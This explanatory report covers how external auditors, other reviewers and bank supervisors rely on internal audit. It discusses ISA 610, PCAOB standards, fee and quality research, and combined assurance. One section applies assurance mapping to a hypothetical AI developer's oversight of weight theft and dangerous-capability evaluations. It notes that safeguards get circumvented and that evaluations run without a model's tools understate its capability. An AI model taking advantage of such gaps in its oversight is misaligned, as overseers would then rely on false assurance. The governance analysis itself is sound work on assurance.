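Both bans remain in force. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 610* (2025) lists a September 2025 update of the 2013 standard as the current edition. The FRC (2025) describes that month's changes as conforming amendments that followed from revisions to other standards. In July 2026, Australia's Federal Register of Legislation still showed *ASA 610* (2013) as in force, with an October 2025 amendment that had not yet taken effect.

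In 2025 the FRC proposed a similar ban for checks of sustainability reports, which companies increasingly ask outsiders to carry out. In Chartered IIA's *Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' Response to the Proposed International Standard* (2025), the internal auditors' body accepted the principle but feared that the wording would discourage outsiders from talking to internal auditors at all. It quoted Sir Donald Brydon, who frequently heard during his 2019 review of British auditing that the UK version of ISA 610 was complex to follow and that external auditors therefore made very little use of internal audit.

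Australian accounting bodies are divided. The Institute of Public Accountants (IPA, 2024) supported a ban on the practice for sustainability work, but Accounting Times' *AUASB told to revise standards on use of internal auditors* (2024) reports that two larger bodies asked the AUASB to reconsider its position.

### The dispute over confirmations

American regulators generally allow direct assistance, but in December 2022 the PCAOB proposed an exception for confirmations, in which an external auditor asks a third party, such as the company's bank or a customer, whether the company's figure for a balance is right. The proposal would have barred internal auditors from selecting the items to confirm, sending the requests or receiving the replies. The PCAOB said it was concerned that someone might intercept and alter the information on the way.

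The IIA (2023) objected that the draft treated internal auditors as untrustworthy without giving an example of one who had tampered with a confirmation. It argued that a blanket rule was unnecessary because AS 2605 already required external auditors to assess the objectivity of anyone who helped them. It also pointed out that the draft let external auditors use outside intermediaries to transmit confirmations if they evaluated the effect on reliability, and it wanted them to judge internal auditors case by case too.

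The PCAOB issued the final standard in September 2023. The IIA (2023) welcomed the removal of the language it disliked and the PCAOB's statement that the board had not meant to cast doubt on internal auditors' competence or objectivity. Board member Duane DesParte said that internal auditors "can and do play an important role providing direct assistance" in many areas of an audit.

The PCAOB (2023) conceded much less on the three steps themselves. The external auditor is still responsible for selecting the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies. Internal auditors can help elsewhere, for example by finding the records behind a disputed balance. The rule took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

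The IIA was right that the draft offered no evidence against internal auditors, but the PCAOB had a reason to keep even honest ones out of these steps. A bank's reply is useful because it comes from outside the company, and it loses some of that value if an employee handles it on the way. In inspections and enforcement cases, the PCAOB had also found auditors failing to keep control of confirmations. The international standard, ISA 610, similarly leaves control of the requests and evaluation of the results to the external auditor.

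### Dividing the work in one audit

Suppose the retailer also sells coats on credit to smaller shops, and the external auditor considers the value of these debts a higher-risk area. Internal audit has already reported on the 400 payments and on stock counts at 12 of the 30 warehouses. Under ISA 610, the external auditor could divide six tasks like this, provided the internal auditors are suitable and the two agreements are in place:

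| Task | Who does it | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the list of unpaid invoices shows correctly how overdue each one is | Internal auditor | Paragraph 30(b) allows limited-judgement work even in a higher-risk area, and the guidance in A38 gives this example |
| Attend counts at six of the other 18 warehouses | Internal auditor | Paragraph 30(c) does not apply, because internal audit has no report of its own on these counts; the work takes little judgement |
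| Gather delivery notes for a shop that disputes its balance | Internal auditor | A37 allows help with assembling information to resolve such differences |
| Decide whether the retailer has set aside enough for bad debts | External auditor | Paragraph 30(b) rules this out, because it needs more than limited judgement in a higher-risk area |
| Send the confirmation requests to the shops and evaluate the replies | External auditor | A37 keeps control of confirmations with the external auditor |
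| Repeat 25 of the 400 payment tests | External auditor | Paragraph 30(c) excludes work that the internal auditors were involved in and internal audit has reported |

In Britain or Australia, the external auditor's own staff would have to do all six. They could still use internal audit's reports on the payments and the first 12 counts, once they had checked that work.

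## Does using internal audit lower the cost or the quality of external audits?

The clearest finding is that external auditors are more willing to use internal audit's work when they think its staff are competent and objective, as the standards require. There is also reasonable evidence that external auditors finish a few days sooner when they rely on internal audit. Studies of cost have mixed results, and researchers have barely examined whether reliance makes external audits better or worse. Most of the evidence on quality comes from the PCAOB's inspectors, who have criticised auditors for using internal audit too little in some places and too much in others.

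Good data are scarce because regulators do not require companies to disclose anything about the quality of their internal audit, a point Ege (2013) made in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* Researchers therefore depend on surveys, private data or the files of a cooperative audit firm.

### Do companies pay less?

Felix, Gramling and Maletta (2001), in *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees*, used a regression to estimate how companies' external audit fees vary with internal audit's contribution to the external audit when other factors, such as company size, stay the same. They found that a larger contribution went with a lower fee, and concluded that companies could save money by investing in internal audit and coordinating its work with the external auditor's.

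Later researchers have not consistently found the same. *The Relationship Between Internal Auditing and External Audit Fees* (2017), a study of Kuwait, reports that earlier studies variously found lower fees, higher fees and no significant relationship. *Internal audit and audit fees*, which covers the top 300 public companies by market value, found that having an internal audit function was associated with higher fees, and that the link had grown stronger since 2000. But the study records only whether a company has internal auditors, so a retailer whose external auditor ignores their work counts the same as one whose external auditor uses all 400 of their payment tests.

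*Some evidence on the impact of internal audit on external audit fees* sets out two common explanations for the conflict. If internal audit substitutes for part of the external audit, the external auditor has less to do and should charge less. But shareholders and boards that worry about managers' conduct may pay for both a larger internal audit unit and a more thorough external audit. Fees would then be higher at companies with strong internal audit, even if every external auditor saved some time by using its work.

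The fee is also an imperfect measure of cost. An external auditor who saves 200 hours might keep the savings as profit instead of lowering the fee. And a $50,000 fee cut doesn't save the company money if its internal auditors spend $60,000 worth of extra time preparing their work for the external auditor.

A better measure is the external auditor's own effort, which *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* examined using the working papers of one of the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms. After adjusting for the risk of misstatement, the degree of reliance on internal audit had no significant effect on the kind or amount of work the external auditors did. Greater reliance did shift some of that work from after the end of the year to during the year.

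If that result is typical, relying on internal audit is unlikely to cut companies' external audit fees by much. But the result comes from a single firm, and other firms may plan their audits differently. A modest saving may also not be statistically significant in a small sample.

### Would the fees have been lower anyway?

There is a selection problem because external auditors prefer to rely on good internal auditors, who are more likely to work at well-run companies with sound controls. Such companies are cheaper to audit and make fewer errors whether or not the external auditor uses internal audit's work.

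As a hypothetical example, take 200 retailers, half with strong controls and half with weak ones. An audit costs $1 million at a strong company and $1.5 million at a weak one, and using internal audit's work saves nothing at all. External auditors rely on internal audit at 80 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones. The average fees are:

With reliance: (80 × $1.0m + 20 × $1.5m) / 100 = $1.10m

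Without reliance: (20 × $1.0m + 80 × $1.5m) / 100 = $1.40m

A researcher who compared these averages would find that companies paid 21% less when their auditors relied on internal audit, even though reliance hadn't saved any of them money.

The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose 2% of the strong companies and 10% of the weak ones publish accounts with a material misstatement, regardless of how the external auditor works. The rate would be 3.6% among companies whose external auditors rely on internal audit and 8.4% among the others. A reader could mistake this for proof that using internal audit more than halves the error rate.

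Comparing companies with strong internal controls only with each other would remove the illusion. Regressions try to do this, but researchers often have only rough signs of how strong the controls are, such as the company's size and industry. The external auditor has been inside the company and knows much more, and decides whether to rely on internal audit partly from that knowledge.

A more convincing test needs something that changes how much auditors rely on internal audit without changing the companies. The British ban on direct assistance did roughly that. Researchers could compare companies whose external auditors used direct assistance before the ban with similar companies whose auditors did not. If fees then rose only at the companies that lost the help, the ban would be the likely cause. Researchers could make the same comparison for misstatements, but these are rare, so the study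 would need a large number of companies.

### Do audits finish sooner?

In a 2015 paper, Mina Pizzini, Shu Lin and Douglas Ziegenfuss used data from 216 organisations to study how many days external auditors took to finish their audits (summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of internal audit research*, 2019). They scored each internal audit function on competence, objectivity, the quality and scope of its fieldwork, and how much the organisation invested in it.

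Audit delay was about 3.1 to 3.9 days shorter where internal audit was of higher quality, which the researchers attributed to staff competence and the quality of fieldwork. The delay was 4.1 to 6.6 days shorter when external auditors relied on work that internal auditors had done independently. The researchers found no such reduction when internal auditors gave direct assistance.

Selection could also explain some of this, since a company that hires competent internal auditors probably also keeps tidier records and closes its books faster. But the result fits well with the working papers from the Big Four firm. If the retailer's internal auditors finish testing payments in June, the external auditor can review the tests in September. That leaves less to do in January, when everybody is waiting for the accounts, though the total amount of work may be the same.

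Direct assistance also plausibly saves less time because the external auditor still has to plan and supervise every test. If much of this work happens after the year ends, the extra help may not let the audit finish much sooner. The data on the 216 organisations don't directly test that explanation.

A few days matter to a listed company because it has a filing deadline and its finance staff are usually answering the auditors' questions until the last day.

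### What makes external auditors rely on internal audit?

*Internal audit standard compliance, potentially competing duties, and external auditors' reliance decision* found that external auditors rated an internal audit function as more competent and objective when it fully complied with the IIA's standards. They also rated internal auditors as more objective when those auditors had no potentially competing duties elsewhere in the company. External auditors who gave higher ratings were more willing to rely on the function.

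These results measure what external auditors believe about internal audit functions that conform to the IIA's standards. The IIA could cite them in support of its proposal to make conformity the American benchmark, but they don't show whether those beliefs are correct. External auditors who overestimated the value of conformity would give the same answers as those who judged it accurately.

*The Internal Audit Functions* surveyed 100 external auditors of companies listed in Tanzania and found that the competence of internal audit did not by itself affect how much they relied on its work. The paper also examined whether competence matters indirectly, by making internal audit more effective. External auditors may care less about internal auditors' certificates than about whether internal audit has found anything useful.

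Internal auditors' pay also matters, because it can affect their objectivity. Lucy Chen and three colleagues surveyed the heads of internal audit at 183 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and matched their answers with financial data for 2006. Journal of Accountancy reports that 81% of the companies offered these heads incentive pay, and 64% of those used stock or stock options. External audit fees were higher where the incentives depended on the company's performance, particularly where the company paid in stock. The researchers attribute this to external auditors seeing these internal auditors as less objective and assessing the risk as higher.

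That explanation is plausible, since a head of internal audit who owns stock may lose money by reporting a serious problem. But the study observed fees, not what the external auditors thought. Companies that pay many people in stock may be harder to audit for other reasons, and the researchers could adjust only for factors they had measured, such as company size, industry and age.

External auditors also have an incentive to rely on internal audit, because doing so lets them plan fewer hours and makes it easier to accept a lower fee. *External Auditors' Reliance on Internal Auditors' Work* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) describes an experiment in which audit managers received a preliminary time budget for an audit and could change it. The researchers tested whether fee pressure from a client affected how far managers relied on the client's internal auditors, and whether an audit partner's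 emphasis on quality and scepticism could counter that pressure. But relying too much on internal audit carries risks, such as a lawsuit or a bad inspection, that an experiment can't fully reproduce.

Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues (2013) reviewed existing studies in *A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance on the Internal Audit*. They found that external auditors' reliance on internal audit depends on the risk in the account and on whether the company employs its internal auditors or hires an outside firm. Wood and Prawitt describe a commercial dispute over which arrangement is better. Outside providers, often large accounting firms, claim that their services are at least as good as an in-house unit's, while the IIA has held that an in-house unit is ideal.

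The review also found that researchers knew very little about how external auditors evaluate the quality of internal audit in practice. Researchers also did not fully understand how external auditors choose where to use internal audit's work, for example why they might use it for payroll but not for revenue.

More recent research has mostly continued to study external auditors' decision to rely on internal audit. Chui, Pike and Martin (2024), in *External Auditor's Reliance Decision on the Internal Audit Function*, surveyed external auditors about the benefits of coordinating with internal audit, what makes coordination work and what prevents reliance. *The effect of the internal audit function's perceived assurance versus advisory purpose* (2024) examines whether external auditors use internal audit more or less depending on whether it mainly checks the company's work or advises its managers.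 These questions are useful, especially to companies deciding how to set up internal audit, but answering them wouldn't show whether the resulting audits were cheaper or better.

### Does reliance affect audit quality?

Using internal auditors' work could plausibly raise or lower the quality of an external audit. The retailer's internal auditors know the warehouses better than an outsider could after a short visit, and using their stock counts leaves the external auditor more time for the difficult estimates. But the external auditor then sees less of the company directly and may repeat the internal auditors' mistakes.

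Bame-Aldred and colleagues found a "paucity of research" on which effect is larger. Yet many people in the profession treat better quality as an established benefit of working together. The Journal of Accountancy article, for instance, introduces the study of bonuses by stating that reliance has been shown to make audits more efficient and effective. The studies it summarises support a gain in speed, but none measures whether the external auditor caught more errors.

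Evidence that companies with good internal audit have fewer misstatements or material weaknesses wouldn't show how reliance affects external audit quality either. Ege examined whether high-quality internal audit deters misconduct by senior managers. If it does, companies with good internal auditors will have more accurate accounts even when the external auditor doesn't use their work. To measure the effect of reliance, a researcher would have to compare companies with equally good internal audit whose external auditors used different amounts of its work.

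### The complaint that auditors used too little

The PCAOB's inspectors review the audit work itself, and their first complaint was that external auditors repeated too many tests. At the time, auditors were following Auditing Standard No. 2 for the new audits of financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At a public meeting in April 2005, companies and others complained about the cost, and some blamed auditors for using too little of the work of internal auditors and other company staff.

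The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), issued a month later, cites a survey of 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion, which had spent an average of $4.36 million and almost 27,000 hours on the first year of compliance. These figures cover all of the companies' compliance work, so they don't show how much of it came from auditors repeating tests. The PCAOB acknowledged that it had not analysed the costs in detail but concluded that they were too high. It also warned that redoing work in low-risk areas could raise costs without a matching improvement in quality.

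That November, the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found the same problem in some of the audits they reviewed. In PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), it gives several possible reasons:

- Some auditors had decided to do everything themselves in the first year, because they thought this was the best way to do a high-quality audit and would make later years more efficient.
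- Many companies had not finished their own testing until close to the end of the year, and auditors who waited for it might have missed their deadlines.
- The standard required auditors to obtain the "principal evidence" for their opinion themselves, and some took this as a rule about quantity.

The PCAOB replied that the requirement was mainly about quality. An auditor's own tests of a risky control should count for more than the same number of tests of a routine one, so adding up hours or tests would be the wrong way to judge compliance. It also found that most firms' manuals divided controls into three categories, each with its own limit on using others' work. These resembled categories that the PCAOB had included in a draft of the standard but dropped from the final version.

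Auditors used more of others' work in the second year. In 2006 inspectors reviewed parts of about 275 audits, and PCAOB's *Report on the Second-Year Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2007) describes what still kept auditors from using more. Most firms set percentage ranges for how much of others' work their auditors could use, and auditors frequently chose the most cautious end. Many repeated a fixed percentage of the tests for every significant account, whatever the risk. Some refused to use tests by managers or their contractors even after judging them competent and objective enough. Others spent a lot of time retesting items the company had already tested and didn't use the results to reduce their other work.

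### Too much reliance in the wrong places

Auditing Standard No. 5, now called AS 2201, replaced the old standard in 2007. Inspectors reviewed the first audits under it and, according to the IIA Netherlands summary, found several cases where auditors could have used more of others' work, such as tests of routine system reports. But they also found numerous cases where auditors had used more than the risk justified, for example on controls over journal entries. A journal entry changes the accounts directly, so a manager can invent revenue with one false entry, and the manager's own subordinates are not the best people to check for this.

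Inspectors then found more widespread problems. In 2010 they examined 309 audits of internal control by eight large firms. In 46 of those audits, or 15%, the firms had too little evidence for their opinion on the controls, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*. In 39 of those 46, they also had too little evidence for their opinion on the accounts. The share of audits with too little evidence about the controls rose to 22% in the 2011 inspections, some of which were not yet final.

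Using others' work without evaluating it enough was one of six common failures, which also included weak testing of managers' reviews. The summary does not count it separately, so reliance may have been a major or minor cause of the 46 failures. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012) lists staff losses, heavy workloads and inadequate training among the possible causes. Auditors who are short of staff have an obvious reason to accept tests that someone else has already done.

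In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, a guide to the problems that inspectors kept finding. *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Howard, 2014) lists reliance on others in high-risk areas that involve significant judgment as one of these problems. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms, summarised the alert for its members in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. The PCAOB's staff used the alert to remind auditors of the existing rules on testing risky controls themselves and checking any work by others that they use.

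More than a decade later, some auditors still get this wrong. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) gives the example of an audit team that used internal audit's work on higher-risk controls without evaluating whether it had a reasonable basis for doing so. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) repeats the example verbatim in a list of deficiencies that staff frequently observe.

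The complaints of too little and too much reliance can both be true. In 2005, most auditors whose work inspectors reviewed had tested risky and routine controls in much the same way, so they wasted effort on routine controls and sometimes gave too little attention to risky ones. An audit firm can make the same mistake with internal audit's work by using the same share of it, say 30%, in every area. The overall percentage might look sensible to an inspector, but the external auditor would be retesting routine payments while relying on the company's own employees to check riskier items such as journal entries.

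### How much can inspections show about quality?

Inspectors can show that an auditor lacked evidence, but a lack of evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The retailer's external auditor might accept internal audit's tests of journal entries without checking them, and every entry might still be genuine. The PCAOB made the same point about its 2010 findings.

CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* states that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. CAQ represents the audit firms under inspection and has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless, but the number is still somewhat reassuring. However, a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it.

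The share of audits that fail inspection also depends on which audits inspectors choose. In 2024, the PCAOB expected to report that the auditor had too little evidence in about 19% of the audits it selected at random and 37% of those it selected for their risk. Heavy reliance on internal audit might be more common in one of these groups, for example because large, complicated companies have bigger internal audit units. Selection would then bias a simple comparison of failure rates again.

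CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports that the share of inspected Big Four audits with this kind of serious deficiency fell from 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024, but questions whether the improvement is real. The figure also covers every kind of audit failure, so it doesn't establish whether auditors have become more careful with internal audit's work.

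The PCAOB could help by publishing how many of the audits it inspects rely heavily on internal audit, and how often those audits have serious deficiencies compared with other audits of similar risk. Its inspectors already read the audit files, which must record the internal audit work that the external auditor used.

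## How do organisations divide coverage among several reviewers?

In a large company, compliance staff, security testers, safety inspectors, certifiers and regulators may all examine the same operations in one year, in addition to the internal and external auditors. Each usually plans its own work. Combined assurance means planning all of this work together, so that somebody covers each major risk and nobody repeats a check without a reason.

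### The King codes

The idea comes from South Africa's King codes of corporate governance. The codes are voluntary and have gone through five versions since 1994, according to IT-Online (2025).

King III, which took effect in March 2010 according to KPMG's *Corporate Governance and King III* (2016), introduced combined assurance. Decaux (2015), in *Internal Auditing and Organizational Governance*, quotes King III's definition of combined assurance, which begins with "integrating and aligning assurance processes in a company". King III makes the audit committee responsible for this coordination. It also calls for the head of internal audit to assess the company's risk management and controls as a whole. No internal audit department can examine everything in a year, so in practice the head has to use other people's work.

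King IV, which followed in 2016, has five "lines of assurance". The law firm Werksmans (2025) lists them as the teams that own the risks, the specialists who oversee those risks, internal assurance providers, external assurance providers, and the board with its committees. Including the board is debatable because directors mostly read what the other four report, so they add scrutiny but little new evidence.

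The current version, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Report* (2025), applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. King V makes the board accountable for combined assurance, though the board can delegate the work to the audit committee. The board should check that a suitable mix of reviewers covers the significant risks. King V lists these reviewers: line managers, risk and compliance specialists, internal auditors, external auditors, other specialists such as actuaries and safety assessors, and regulatory inspectors. The board should also hold assurance providers accountable for working without bias or interference. This is harder with inspectors, because a company can include a regulator's visit in its plan but can't decide what the regulator examines.

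### What does the IIA require?

Internal auditors in other countries have a similar duty under Standard 9.5 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The head of internal audit must coordinate with the company's internal and external assurance providers and consider relying on their work. If the head can't achieve enough coordination, he or she must tell senior management and, if necessary, the board. When internal audit relies on another provider's work, its head must document the basis for doing so and remains responsible for internal audit's conclusions.

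Under the guidance attached to the standard, the head of internal audit should decide whether to rely on another provider's work by considering the provider's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, experience and qualifications, how carefully it planned and documented the work, and whether its findings rest on enough reliable evidence. If the reliance will be long-term, the two sides should agree in writing on the testing and evidence required. For example, internal auditors relying on a security team's monthly tests of access to model weights might agree with the team on how many accounts it will test and which logs it will keep.

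Standard 9.5 doesn't require internal auditors to repeat any of another reviewer's tests before relying on them. The guidance mentions retesting only as an option when internal auditors have decided they can't rely on the work. IIA-Australia's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) adds that where other teams' checks already work well, internal audit may confirm this instead of auditing the business activity itself.

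Relying on another reviewer's work could cause trouble when that reviewer relied on a third. Suppose the developer's internal auditors judge the security team competent and accept its tests, and a private assessor then wants to use the internal audit report. A financial auditor in that position would have to repeat some of internal audit's tests, but here internal audit has not done any. The assessor would have to go back to the security team's tests, which are one of the company's own controls.

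### Building an assurance map

An assurance map is a grid that shows which reviewers cover which risks, and how well. The IIA recommends it as one way to find gaps and duplication.

The first step is to list the risks, including those that managers think they have under control. In *Implementing combined assurance* (Decaux and Sarens, 2015), an external audit partner said that a company should check these too, to make sure "management is not in some dreamland". The next step is to list the reviewers and find out what each one actually examined. An auditor at the same company warned that a reviewer might do wonderful work that doesn't address any of the top ten risks.

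Then somebody has to grade the evidence. One company in the study planned to rate reviewers from zero, for no activity, to five, for a systematic and detailed audit. A simpler scale is enough for an example:

- 1 means that the reviewer read policies or interviewed staff;
- 2 means that the reviewer examined records that somebody else had produced;
- 3 means that the reviewer gathered its own evidence by testing.

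The map also needs to show how old the evidence is, since some kinds go out of date faster than others. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect audits of access controls and monitoring to stay current longer, and audits of who makes decisions to stay current longest. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer might therefore set evidence to expire after 4 months for dangerous-capability tests, 12 months for weight theft and incident response, and 24 months for release decisions.

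Here is a map for a hypothetical developer. Each cell gives the depth grade and the age of the reviewer's report.

| Risk (evidence expires after) | Safety evaluation team | Security team | Internal audit | Private assessor | Government institute | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft (12 months) | – | 3, 2 months | 3, 3 months | 3, 4 months | – | Repetition |
| Dangerous-capability testing (4 months) | 3, 3 months | – | – | 2, 2 months | 2, 1 month | Covered three times |
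| Release decisions (24 months) | – | – | 2, 14 months | 1, 5 months | – | Covered |
| Incident response (12 months) | – | 3, 20 months | – | 1, 6 months | – | Gap |

Incident response is the obvious gap in coverage. The security team last ran a drill 20 months ago, and the private assessor has only read the plan since then, so nobody has recent evidence that the company could contain a real incident.

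Release decisions look adequate. Internal auditors compared the minutes of past release meetings with the company's rules, and the way the company makes these decisions probably hasn't changed much in 14 months.

For weight theft, three reviewers tested the same list of accounts within a few months. Next time, the company could ask one of them to search for other copies of the weights, such as a forgotten backup. That would take a similar amount of work and might find something new.

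### Three reviews of one dataset

The "covered three times" cell is wrong for dangerous-capability testing, which looks like the best-covered risk after weight theft. Only the safety evaluation team put any questions to the model. It asked 400 questions about biological weapons and graded the answers. The private assessor regraded a sample of those answers, and the government institute read all of them and checked the team's statistics.

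Suppose the safety team tests the model without the search tool that customers will have. The model gives weaker answers than it would in real use, and the team concludes that the risk is low. The assessor and the institute could catch a badly graded answer, but they can't see what the model would have written with the tool, so all three would report the same wrong conclusion.

The report dates also make the evidence look newer than it is. The institute's report is a month old and the safety team's is three months old, but the team collected the answers two months before it wrote its report. All three conclusions therefore rest on five-month-old evidence, which is older than the developer's own limit allows.

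The IIA's description of an assurance map covers the risks, the reviewers and the level of assurance, but not where each reviewer got its evidence. A developer can add the source and its date to every cell, then count sources instead of reviewers. The corrected cell would read "one source, five months old, expired". To add a second source, the institute could write its own questions and put them to the current model with the search tool switched on. Even 50 new questions might be more useful than a fourth review of the old answers.

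### What have studies found?

Decaux and Sarens conducted 23 interviews at six multinationals between September 2011 and February 2012. The companies worked in mining, banking and communications, and had their headquarters in Europe, South Africa or Australia. The researchers concluded that a company needs six things for combined assurance:

- a mature system for managing risk;
- a common understanding of what combined assurance is;
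- one person to lead it;
- agreement on which risks need assurance;
- a map of who covers them;
- a combined report for the board.

None of the six companies had reached formal reporting. One mining company started discussing combined assurance in 1997 and took 14 years to reach the next step, because its risk management was not mature enough. The delay may have been sensible, since a coverage map can only show gaps for risks that someone has listed.

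Most of the interviewees were internal auditors, and the companies had volunteered. The study is therefore a good source on what enthusiasts for combined assurance find difficult, but it can't show whether the approach catches more failures.

Decaux cites a 2010 survey by the IIA's British and Irish body in which only 8% of organisations had a combined assurance programme. As reasons for failing to coordinate, 40% mentioned differences in the reviewers' terms and methods, 34% the difficulty of finding a coordinator, and 27% the reviewers' self-interest. Decaux also analysed 186 survey responses from internal auditors and found that adoption of combined assurance was associated with the number of assurance providers, how the organisation oversaw risk, and other features of its governance.

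In *Evaluating combined assurance as a new credibility enhancement technique*, Zhou, Simnett and Hoang (2019) studied South African companies' annual integrated reports, which cover both finances and sustainability. When companies communicated the details of their combined assurance, analysts' profit forecasts were more accurate and closer to each other. For companies about which investors had less information, communicating these details was also associated with a narrower bid–ask spread, the difference between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. The spread tends to widen when traders fear that others know more than they do.

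Zúñiga Pérez and Pincheira Lucas (2025), in *Combined Assurance Models and Sustainability Assurance*, found similar associations in 630 reports from 2013 to 2015. They recorded only whether a company used combined assurance, so a thorough programme and a token one counted the same. Donkor, Trireksani and Djajadikerta (2025), in *The role of integrated reporting and earnings management on the combined assurance*, scored how well 85 large Johannesburg-listed companies described their combined assurance from 2011 to 2020. The average score was only 0.213 out of 1. Companies with better descriptions tended to have shares that were easier to trade.

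As with audit fees, selection could explain some of these associations, since well-run companies may both describe their assurance more fully and be easier to forecast. The studies also measure what investors believe or do, and a description of combined assurance might make investors more confident without improving the company's controls.

*How Does Combined Assurance Affect the Reliability of Integrated Reports* (Hoang and Phang, 2020) describes three experiments on investors' judgements. Learning about a company's combined assurance restored investors' willingness to invest after bad news or when the audit report pointed to uncertain estimates. In the third experiment, it did so even when the audit report pointed to a risk of manipulated accounts. The investors' response may be reasonable if coordination really reduces the risk, but investors who read only that several reviewers worked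 together could not tell whether those reviewers had all used the same dataset.

### Does coordination remove second looks?

The main objection to combined assurance is that it can stop a second reviewer from finding what the first one missed. Decaux and Sarens describe a pilot project in which two teams examined the same thing at the same time without working together. One team said it was good, and the other said it was okay but had issues. The disagreement was useful because it showed the company that one team might have missed something or used too low a standard, though Decaux and Sarens treat it as an argument for a common method. If the teams had agreed on one method and one report beforehand, the board might have heard only that everything was good.

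Companies may also use coordination to cut the number of reviews. A bank in the same study saw combined assurance as a way to reduce its external audit fees. One of the mining companies went further and merged its internal audit and sustainability departments. The IIA's *Combined Assurance* (2015) advises against merging functions as a way to coordinate, because merging makes it harder for auditors to stay independent and objective.

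Supporters reply that reviewers who don't coordinate leave gaps and exhaust the people they examine. The IIA's *Combined Assurance*, a later brief, calls this exhaustion "audit fatigue". The problem is plausible, but the studies above don't measure it.

The argument about gaps is easier to test with numbers. Suppose a company has four risks, each with one hidden flaw, and five reviewers who each have time to examine one risk. A reviewer who examines a risk has a one in five chance of missing the flaw. If all five choose their risks at random, each has a 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5 chance of finding any particular flaw. The expected number of flaws that nobody finds is:

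4 × (1 − 1/5)^5 ≈ 1.3

If they coordinate, four reviewers can take one risk each and the fifth can take a second look at one of them. The expected number of missed flaws falls by half:

3 × 0.2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64

But suppose each of the five would otherwise have examined all four risks. The expected number of missed flaws would then be 4 × 0.2^5, or about 0.001. Dividing up the risks would save 15 of the 20 reviews, but the company would miss 500 times as many flaws.

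That last comparison assumes that the five reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same dataset for each risk, and each dataset had a one in five chance of hiding the flaw, they would miss 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 flaws on average, even after 20 reviews. That is more than five coordinated reviews with separate evidence would miss.

Coordination helps most when reviewers have little time and would otherwise all examine the same risks, but it does the most harm when it replaces separate evidence about a risk that could cause a disaster. An AI developer could reasonably have one reviewer lead on release decisions and another on incident response, but it should keep at least two separate sources of evidence on theft of model weights and on dangerous capabilities.

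The reviewers can still coordinate their timetables, so that the same engineers don't face three sets of interviews in one week. For the most serious risks, it would be better if each reviewer wrote down its own results before seeing the others'. A government institute might also want to keep its test questions secret from the developer. The head of internal audit can fill in the map without seeing the questions, and needs to know only which model the institute tested, when, and whether the institute collected its own answers.

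## How do bank supervisors use the work of banks' auditors?

Bank supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks operate safely and obey the law. Their examiners read a bank's records, question its staff and tell it to fix the problems they find. Examiners can't check everything a large bank does, but the bank's internal auditors work there all year and are allowed to look at any part of it.

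Supervisors are also better protected than most outsiders when they use internal auditors' work. A financial auditor who loses confidence in a company's internal auditors can do more testing or refuse to give a clean opinion. A supervisor can also return the next month, demand the internal auditors' files and order the board to fix the internal audit function.

### The Basel Committee's guidance

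The main international guidance is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *The internal audit function in banks* (2012). The committee, which brings together central banks and supervisors from many countries, drew on lessons from the 2008 financial crisis in writing it. Members have agreed to implement the committee's standards in full, but this document is only a guideline. The committee restated the guidance in *Internal audit and control frameworks* (January 2026).

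Fifteen of the 20 principles in the Basel Committee's "The internal audit function in banks" describe a good internal audit function, and the other five cover what supervisors should do. Supervisors should meet the internal auditors periodically to discuss risks, findings and the audit plan, and decide case by case whether senior managers attend. They may also ask for internal audit reports.

Supervisors should then assess the bank's internal audit function, including its authority within the bank, its competence and how the bank pays its senior auditors. The Basel Committee suggests using grades so supervisors can compare banks and follow changes over time. The assessment helps supervisors decide how far to use internal audit's work and how to plan their own.

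If the function is inadequate, the supervisor should require the board to write a plan to fix it. The supervisor reviews the plan, can demand changes, and monitors progress. It should also be ready to set a deadline and take formal action.

The committee warns banks against relying on supervisors in return. A bank's audit committee should not conclude that internal audit works well just because the supervisor has found nothing wrong. Otherwise the supervisor and the board might each trust internal audit because the other seems satisfied.

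The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidance on external auditors, *External audits of banks* (2014), is stricter in one respect. It states that supervisors and external auditors should share information, but neither should substitute the other's work for its own. The committee kept this rule in *External audit* (2026).

Supervisors are more cautious about relying on external auditors than on internal auditors, even though external auditors are independent of the bank. This is probably because external auditors check whether the accounts are accurate, and a bank can publish accurate accounts and still run out of money a month later. Internal audit's work on risk controls is closer to what supervisors want to know.

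### How American examiners rate internal audit

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many American banks and their parent companies. It gives guidance to its examiners in numbered supervisory letters, two of which deal with internal audit.

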